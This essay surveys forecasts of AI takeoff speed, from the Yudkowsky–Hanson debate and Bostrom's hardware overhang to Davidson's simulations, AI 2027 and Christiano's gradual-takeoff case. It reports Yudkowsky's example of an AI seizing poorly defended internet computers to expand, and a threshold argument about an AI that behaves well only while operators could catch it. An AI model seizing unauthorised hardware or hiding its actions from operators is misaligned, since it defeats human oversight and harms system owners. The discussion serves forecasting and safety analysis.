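Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), from that debate, gives a more general reason to expect extremes. He argued that once an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, the process should either peter out or explode, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. One commenter objected that the growth rate can take any value, so no line separates fast from slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a take-off of six months when he had given up on quantitative predictions. He answered that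 human timescales are a narrow band in a vast range, like liveable temperatures in the universe, and that an AI would probably develop either faster or slower than that.

The second commenter replied that AI would start inside the band. People would do the early work, possibly for many years, and the AI would rely on the human economy for some time afterwards. This position seems stronger, because a process that begins at human speed has to pass through intermediate speeds as it accelerates, unless something makes it jump.

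### Bostrom's ratio and spare hardware

Bostrom looked for things that could cause such a jump. In *Superintelligence* he expressed the speed of a take-off as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Once the AI does most of the work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, and the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it halves each time intelligence doubles, the result is the same runaway series as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's model. If it doubles each time intelligence doubles, the AI improves by the same amount every year.

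The ratio can't be used to predict the speed of a take-off, because nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance. Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be low near human level. A single missing insight might hold AI back for years while everything else improves, so that the system leaps ahead when someone finds it. A machine that learns to read with understanding could quickly absorb a library of human knowledge. People may also misjudge distances on the scale of intelligence. The gap between a dull person and Einstein looks enormous to us but is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a human, so an AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might cross the rest quickly.

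His other reason is spare hardware, or a "hardware overhang". If the software for human-level AI arrives late, the world will already have far more computing power than the software needs, and the AI can expand onto it at once. Software that arrives early will barely fit on the best machines, and growth will have to wait for new ones. A long delay before human-level AI could therefore make the take-off more abrupt.

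*Hard Takeoff* describes how an AI could speed up its own improvement by gaining more hardware. In its example, an AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a great many, and gains 10,000 times the computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the changes would take five years. Every later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it contributes more to the next improvement. Yudkowsky contrasts the fivefold growth of our ancestors' brains over five million years with an AI's spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

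### The debate with Hanson

Hanson thought this picture was wrong about where progress comes from. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes the exchange. Hanson agreed that tools can improve one another. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to build better tools, until it can suddenly undercut most of the world's industries. He then described a man who had come close to trying this.

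In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart understood that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users.

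Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He mainly emphasized what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that finds a better way to think can use it to look for further improvements.

They also disagreed about how easily improvements would spread. Yudkowsky attributes China's faster economic growth, about 8% a year compared with Australia's 3%, to its ability to cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees, however, gained nothing from improvements in the brains of human ancestors, because the genes did not pass between the species. If AI projects are like countries, the whole field accelerates together, but if they are like species, a project might turn a seven-day lead into a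 decisive advantage.

How far improvements spread depends partly on how fast they come. Rivals can copy an idea in months but not in five seconds, Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme case, so with high enough returns the leader would pull too far ahead to catch, however open the field was. But this argument for one project's dominance assumes a very fast take-off, so someone who doubts the speed has no reason to accept it.

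*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of a scenario he rejects, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson would want evidence that AI advances are unusually lumpy, with a few big steps accounting for most of the gains. In *How Different AGI Software?* he suggests collecting statistics on this, and says that such an explosion has a chance above zero but has received too much attention.

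### What large training runs bear out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares the debate's predictions with what happened next. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. But the computing power used to train AI systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and most of the important advances depended on it. Hanson had put more weight on hardware and on scaling up older methods. However, he was wrong about Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that he thought promising and Yudkowsky thought hopeless.

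Hanson was also more accurate than Yudkowsky about how easily improvements would spread between projects. In 2008 every project seemed to have its own design, and Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them. Most of the field has since adopted a single design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images alike. What a model has learned spreads much less easily than better methods do. Commenters on the comparison point out that companies still mostly train each new model from scratch, and that two separately trained language models cannot easily pool what they have learned.

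The greatest difficulty for a take-off in hours is the training run. Yudkowsky pictured an AI that rewrites its own source code, but a language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the code around them is comparatively short. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* expected something like this in 2008, writing that the code would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would be a mass of learned coefficients that the AI might struggle to reorganise. Training takes weeks or months, so a round of improvement that includes a training run cannot finish in hours. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from such shorter loops to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same.

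So far, getting stuck and breaking through also don't look like the only possible outcomes. AI systems already write code and run experiments for their successors, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. This does not quite refute Yudkowsky, because his claim was about an AI improving itself without outside help, and people still direct much of the work.

Other premises have held up better. Algorithms improve quickly, though some of the gains depended on larger training runs. Spare hardware also exists, though not in the form Bostrom imagined. Frontier AI arrived on some of the world's largest computers and used much of their capacity. But the chips that train or serve one model can run millions of copies of the next, so a company could greatly enlarge its automated research staff without building anything, by diverting computing power from customers.

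To bring about a take-off in hours, those copies would probably need to avoid the long training run, for example by making large improvements directly to a finished model's weights. They could then improve the model as fast as they could test changes on existing chips. A single training run could also produce a fast take-off if it resulted in a model far beyond human ability when its predecessor had been below human level. The months of training would hardly count, because Bostrom measures take-off from the point at which a system reaches human level.

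## The case for years of AI progress within months

A take-off that lasts months leaves time for a few training runs, so it doesn't need the shortcuts that a take-off in hours depends on. It does need AI systems that can do all the research at an AI company, and enough undiscovered software improvements that work on the chips the company already has. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these two conditions could plausibly make progress accelerate. A few months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated how far this acceleration might go.

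### Why the argument holds chips fixed

Eth and Davidson start from the point at which AI can replace any researcher at a leading AI company who could work remotely. They then assume that the stock of chips stops growing, though they don't expect this to happen. If progress would still accelerate, then the years it takes to design chips and build factories, which skeptics often cite, can't rule out a fast take-off. Acceleration without new chips would also matter for regulation, because most proposals track chips or limit the computation used in training, and would miss a jump that came from better algorithms.

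The first boost comes from the number of copies a company can run. In early 2025, the chips that trained a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and Eth and Davidson expected this to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems that can do all the research might be slow and expensive. If one of them needed thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until someone made them more efficient. As a rough guess, Eth and Davidson think the doubling time for AI efficiency could fall from about six months to a month or two.

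What happens next depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In their illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. Later doublings take more papers:

| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
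| Progress slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress holds steady | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three cases. In the last one, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many fit into eight months. Doublings come at a constant pace when each takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to returns to software research (r) of 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 0.5 to 2 with chips held fixed, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

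Progress that is slowing down could still be fast for a while. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI capacity would then grow about thirtyfold in a little under a year without new chips, perhaps similar to the recent pace with them. A government that stopped the supply of chips at this point might therefore not get the pause it wanted. If r is instead 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

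Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay this process but not prevent it. Suppose a run takes two months and training then becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could make the next run a third as long and still train a system with ten times the effective compute. As long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, progress can keep accelerating.

### How the simulation works

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), begins when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. "Software" here covers everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data and scaffolds, and it doubles when it improves by as much as running twice the number of copies would be worth. Each run of the simulation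 has four steps:

1. Divide the recent doubling time of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at three months, by the initial speed-up from automation. A speed-up of 8 makes the first doubling take about eleven days.
2. Use r, and the benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel, to calculate how long the next doubling takes.
3. Lower r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero when software cannot improve any further.
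4. Repeat, then find the year and the four months that contained the most progress.

Davidson and Houlden ran this model many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges they considered plausible. For the initial speed-up, they used a range of 2 to 32 times, with 8 in the middle. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who had guessed how much faster AI would progress with the same 900-fold workforce. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5. If software supplies half of all progress, it would have to improve about ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, such as catching bugs or running smaller experiments, their combined estimates had software improving 28 times as fast.

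A standard economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up in AI progress, which comes from multiplying a factor of 5.5 for thinking 30 times as fast by a factor of 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate, partly because weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

The assumed values of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, which gives a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump. At the middle values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

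The last main input is how much better software can get. Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning, which takes about 10^24 operations over a lifetime. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28, which leaves four factors of ten to gain before AI learns as efficiently as a person. They allow for two to six. They then list ways to improve on human learning:

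| Possible improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
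| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. That leaves a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this total as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. The largest well-documented gain in the historical record they cite is far smaller, at about two factors of ten over three years.

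### Three years of progress in one

The simulation gave these probabilities:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden trust only the first digit, so they report about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The years in the table are years of overall AI progress. With chips fixed, three such years require six years' worth of software progress.

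For comparison, three years passed between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and the first ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This time the starting point would be AI that already matched expert researchers. Davidson and Houlden also use Greenblatt's estimate that six years of progress might provide a thousand times as many copies, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. A company starting with 30,000 expert-level systems working at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million much better ones working at 120 times human speed.

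The initial jump in pace explains most of the one-year result. A sixfold pace held for a year is enough for three years of overall progress, and about 60% of the speed-ups in the simulation's range are above six. Making the same progress in four months takes an 18-fold pace. Only about a fifth of the range is that high, but 41% of the runs still make three years of progress in four months, because progress keeps accelerating in many of them. Assuming a constant pace after the initial jump would therefore give almost the same figure for one year but only half the figure for four months.

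The limits of software matter more for fitting ten years of progress into one. Ten years of progress needs ten factors of ten of improvement, so if software has only six left before it reaches its limits, it can't produce that much progress at any speed. Thirty years in one would need thirty factors of ten, so Davidson and Houlden rule it out unless AI comes to improve in some entirely new way.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, that would be five years of overall progress in one year, which is between the two thresholds in the table.

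Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In the first, the company has to use some of its software gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. This changes the results by no more than two percentage points, partly because training runs can lengthen again once progress slows. In the second, AI's contribution builds up gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. They attribute the rise to more generous inputs, since a simulation that starts earlier has more improvements left to find.

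They also expect the supply of chips to keep growing in reality, which would speed up progress. Davidson estimates that tripling the number of chips might make progress two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress would take six months instead of twelve. But he thinks the full year might still bring only about eleven years of progress, because r would by then have fallen below 1. AI could also help to design and manufacture chips, a slower feedback loop that the simulation leaves out.

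### Guesses with decimal places

When Davidson presented the simulation on an online forum, one reader objected that it was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of the inputs. The reader asked why the gain from a better learning algorithm should be 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. The reader worried that people who saw equations, thousands of random draws and a table of percentages would overestimate the evidence behind them.

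Davidson agreed that this part of the estimate was especially ungrounded and said the true uncertainty about the limits was much wider than his range, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes. But he didn't agree that the model was too elaborate. Its core is four lines of code, most of the paper is about estimating the inputs, and anyone who prefers other inputs can try them. He also removed the word "exactly" from a sentence that had said the paper would evaluate exactly how dramatic the explosion would be.

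Another reader then noticed that the upper figures for improving on human learning multiply to 14 factors of ten, not 12 as the paper had said. Davidson corrected the error, kept the reduced figure of 10 in the main results, and reran the simulation with 16 to see which results depended on the disputed guess. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years hardly changed. So the objection to that guess doesn't weaken the three-year result much. That result depends much more on the initial speed-up, and the evidence for the speed-up includes guesses from only five people.

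Training data is another weak point. Much recent progress came from using text that already existed on the internet, a one-time gain that AI researchers can't repeat, however many there are. Davidson called this one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about an intelligence explosion. AI systems would have to make their own training material, for example by building practice environments or by doing tasks and recording the results. He thinks this material might turn out better than internet text, which is poorly suited to teaching practical work.

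### AI 2027's milestones

The best-known forecast of a take-off within about a year uses a different method. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. They divide the take-off into gaps between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
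- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the best human researcher than that person is ahead of the company's median researcher, by a factor of two on a logarithmic scale.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

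For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI's help and with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work at the start and end of the gap, and assume the speed-up grows in between. They call these speed-ups progress multipliers and measure them against the same company working without AI, rather than against an earlier period.

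| Gap | Time for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

The figures in the table are medians. The median for the whole path is about a year, which is longer than the three simulated times added together because some simulated cases are extremely slow.

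Kokotajlo and Lifland get the 19 years by supposing that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to build a superhuman AI researcher. The second stage raises the total research effort by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next gap is twice as wide, so the total has to grow by half two more times, to about 34 years' worth, which takes another 19 years. If the second stage took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

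They derived the speed-up of 25 in a similar way. If researchers thought 30 times as fast but had no more chips, each hour of thought would have a thirtieth of the computing power behind it. From informal polls, they estimated that progress would then be about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. They then roughly halved the result, because near-identical copies would share the same blind spots, and got 26.

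A second survey-based method gave 24, but a third, which multiplied together the speed-ups from a list of sources, gave 417. They discarded 417 as too high, although they had used the same kind of list to estimate the superhuman coder's speed-up of 5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that slow tasks don't put a fixed cap on the speed of research. If running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can go at most twice as fast by the usual reasoning. An AI that chose much more informative experiments could exceed that limit by learning more from each one. Kokotajlo and Lifland did a small survey of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The typical answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers. The respondents credited about a threefold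 gain to better choice of experiments alone.

Their uncertainty is much wider than "about a year" suggests. Their 80% range for how long people working alone would take to close the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. For the whole take-off, the range runs from about three months to more than seventy years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. That month, a new model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced it. The new model assumes smaller speed-ups before AI research is fully automated.

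Davidson and Houlden put the probability of an explosion faster than *AI 2027*'s middle forecast at about 20%. Their main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland is about how to value new abilities. Davidson mostly measures how much less computation newer systems need to match an older one, then doubles the returns to account for AI also becoming more capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling is far too little. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could study for billions of years without playing as well as the top chess programs, so a better algorithm may reach a level that no amount of extra effort with an older one could.

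### Research that suits machines

All these forecasts begin once AI can do the research, or at least the programming. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this may come soon because AI research suits machines unusually well. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030, after automated research had compressed a great deal of progress into a single year.

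His main evidence is mathematics. In 2024 AI models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition, but in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. These systems do best on questions that someone has already stated clearly, where they can try one approach after another and combine ideas from distant fields. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence they can ask profound questions or open up new areas of mathematics.

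Patel thinks that this limitation matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians value new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures, because they want to understand the subject. AI companies mainly want models that are smarter or cheaper to train, and they can measure both, so they would benefit greatly from working through thousands of possible improvements, even if this produced no new theory. Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because several of them had already seen that its central idea was useful.

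The comparison with mathematics is weaker on cost. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but testing a training method takes chips, and a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one. Patel also expects the resulting AI to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, noting that AI agents can quickly test changes to AI systems, while progress in a field such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive real-world results.

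A reader who uses AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the progress the essay described. In his reply, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He called it "totally wrong" to assume that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work. A system could have these weaknesses in most jobs and still be very good at research whose results can be clearly scored.

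The broadest statement of the case so far comes from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. In its September 2026 summary, Chan and colleagues write that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. In the full paper, they examine four things that might hold progress back. They find the evidence on diminishing returns favourable but limited, and the evidence on computing power and data mixed. They have only indirect evidence, from economic models, on tasks that are hard to automate, and no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with a software intelligence explosion, but that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough to trigger one.

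Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the possibility now has support well beyond the small group that first modelled it. But Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on the numbers.

Some sceptics also take the possibility seriously. The AI researcher Ege Erdil co-wrote a critique in 2025 arguing that a software intelligence explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil now sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

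## The case for an acceleration spread over years

Forecasts of a take-off in hours or months mostly start from AI that can already do the work of AI researchers. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano argued that the main disagreement is about what happens before that point. He expected weaker AI systems to have changed the world radically by then, with economic growth rising through intermediate rates. The test that compares four-year and one-year doublings of world output comes from this essay. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed its arguments and disagreed about most of them.

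### A slightly worse system first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That system would already bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The same reasoning applies to the system before it, and so on back to the present. Christiano rejects the alternative, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

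He relies heavily on the profit motive. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a system that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. A government seeking a military advantage would have had a similar reason to move early.

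In the 2021 exchange, Christiano also explained how he would estimate the speed. AI's contribution to research starts small but grows faster than the human contribution. When it overtakes the human contribution, progress is still running at something like its old pace. How fast progress then accelerates depends on how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which Christiano put at about a year rather than weeks. He saw no reason why AI should suddenly take over research at a stage when its ability doubles every ten seconds.

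This "slow" take-off is still extremely fast by historical standards. Christiano suggested that after AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into a single year. (By November 2026 he expected much faster change than he had in these early writings.)

Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* describes a similar scenario for the economy, in which world output doubles in ten years, then in five, two, one and finally half a year. The last four doublings multiply output sixteenfold in eight and a half years. By the post's historical estimates, the most recent sixteenfold increase took more than 75 years. Christiano had little idea whether such an acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

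### Whether anyone builds the weaker system

The profit argument holds only if several competitors can build the intermediate systems and are free to use them. Yudkowsky doubted that the leading project would have close rivals. He pointed to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In his view, it shocked specialists because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many existing ideas into one working system.

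Christiano answered that large leaps are easiest in fields where few people have spent much money. A big team that takes up a neglected problem can get far ahead of the previous trend. He thought something like this explained DeepMind's success at the board game Go. He expected AI to attract trillions of dollars of research spending before it became transformative, which would leave no neglected problem of that size for one team to work on.

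The industry has since come to look more like Christiano's description. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models by broadly similar methods and sell access to successive generations of them. He also predicted a run of "crappy coding assistants", each slightly less crappy than the last, that would speed up programming a great deal before anything more dramatic happened. In 2021 he thought the best one available, OpenAI's Codex, was still not useful. Coding assistants have since improved through many versions, and they now write code for their successors.

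But the premise could fail later on. A company might keep its best system for its own research and release only older ones. Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale. Christiano accepted that a sudden take-off was very likely if people would not or could not use AI for AI research, and then one day changed their minds. Competition also gives less protection as progress speeds up. If the leader is moving at ten times the old pace, a rival six months behind is missing five years' worth of ordinary progress, and its system may be much worse.

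### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's deeper objection was that a system can have almost the same design as its successor but entirely different effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain a reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

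Thresholds can also come from the system's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it misbehaved, but an AI that can hide everything lacks that reason. A small gain in the ability to conceal could therefore change an AI's behaviour completely, and its operators could not have predicted the change from its earlier good behaviour.

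His favourite example was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so their usefulness could jump when something else changed. He argued that AI developers aim for usefulness from the beginning, and if general intelligence helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a weak form.

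Yudkowsky agreed that human evolution and AI development differ, but thought the human case still showed something about what is possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes turned an ape into a species that can build nuclear power stations, although its ancestors had evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another. He inferred that some small changes in design must bring very wide abilities, and that an AI developer might find such a change before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

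Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to their central disagreement when they discussed self-improvement. Christiano had written that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky did not dispute the order, but asked whether "before" meant five years or five days. He noted that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on the scale of evolution, and suggested that the equivalent for AI might be a month.

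So we can't tell how long the world will have with a slightly worse predecessor just from knowing that there will be one. Christiano needs a separate argument for a gap of years, and his best one is the observed rate of improvement. General-purpose models have taken years to move up through the human range in programming, which counts against a single decisive insight in that field. This is weaker evidence about a later system that does all the research itself, because the rate of improvement could then be very different.

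### Doublings of output since the Stone Age

Christiano also appealed to economic history, where most accelerations have been gradual in the sense of his test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found only two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000. At the rate of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

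There was also a near miss after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years following a long decline.

Two exceptions in twelve thousand years offer only limited reassurance, because both occurred during the spread of farming. Economic historians usually count only two great accelerations in this period, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the agricultural one failed the test. Machines that take over human thinking might be a change of that kind.

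Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treats history as a series of steady growth rates separated by transitions. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a much faster-growing sector becomes large enough to set the pace for the whole economy. A simple version of the model, revised in 2000, adds together four such modes:

| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time |
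|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Unnamed | 1730 | 58 years |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years |

Hanson found the 58-year mode hard to interpret, since it seemed to reflect only how drawn out the shift to industry was. He preferred a version with three modes that can blend into one another. In this version, farming displaced hunting abruptly, perhaps because they competed for the same land and labour, while industry took over gradually because it and farming helped each other. The next transition could likewise be more gradual if AI mostly makes human workers more productive than if it mostly replaces them.

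If a new growth mode were faster than industry by as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in Hanson's preferred version of his model, and every 18 days or so to every four years in the simple version. Hanson also modeled a switch to 2.3-week doublings that was as gradual as the industrial transition. In the last year before anyone noticed, the new mode would raise the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its existing value, so 4% growth would become at most 4.016%. The next year, the growth rate would rise by 6% of its existing value. Within six years of that, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

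Other economists see one long acceleration in the same record. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits a single curve, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BC. The growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. This makes p equal to 1.55 in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The median year in which the model's output reaches infinity is 2047.

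Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. A famous forecast from 1960 gives reason for caution. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same kind of curve to world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had instead slowed to about 1% a year by the time Roodman wrote.

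The data are too poor to settle whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps. For most of the period, economists estimate world output from rough guesses about population. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman acknowledged that his smooth model, fitted to the data up to 1700, gave only about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. Christiano agreed that nobody could really tell whether growth had been accelerating in the run-up to the Industrial Revolution.

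The recent record also counts against expecting the acceleration to resume by itself. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 but by only about 3.5% after it had doubled three more times. Previously, apart from brief fluctuations, growth was always faster after three doublings. Growth has accelerated enormously before, but the case for expecting it to do so in the coming years has to rest on the effects of AI.

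### Davidson's model of 2023

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to make the case for a years-long acceleration with a calculation that treats take-off as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do all cognitive tasks to that needed for one that could do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

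There is little evidence about the size of this gap. Modest differences in brain size seem to go with large differences in intelligence, which suggests a small gap. Automating just a fifth of someone's job is also hard in practice, so AI may do little until it can do nearly everything. But the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, and AI suits some far better than others, which suggests a large gap.

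The speed depends on spending, the price of computing power and the quality of algorithms. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimate that effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. During the take-off, he expected spending to grow more slowly as companies reached the limits of their budgets and of the world's supply of chips. AI would meanwhile help to improve both chips and algorithms, perhaps doubling or tripling the rate of progress there. The slides give three cases:

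| Case | Increase needed in effective compute | Growth per year | Length of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10-fold | 100-fold | 6 months |
| Middle | about 3,000-fold | 20-fold | 3 years |
| Conservative | 100 million-fold | 3-fold | 16 years |

In Davidson's full model, with his best-guess inputs, people working without AI's help would take about 12 years to close the gap, and AI's help cuts this to about five. When the inputs vary at random, the median falls to about three years. This is partly because the gap can't be very large if AI able to do every task turns out to be fairly easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

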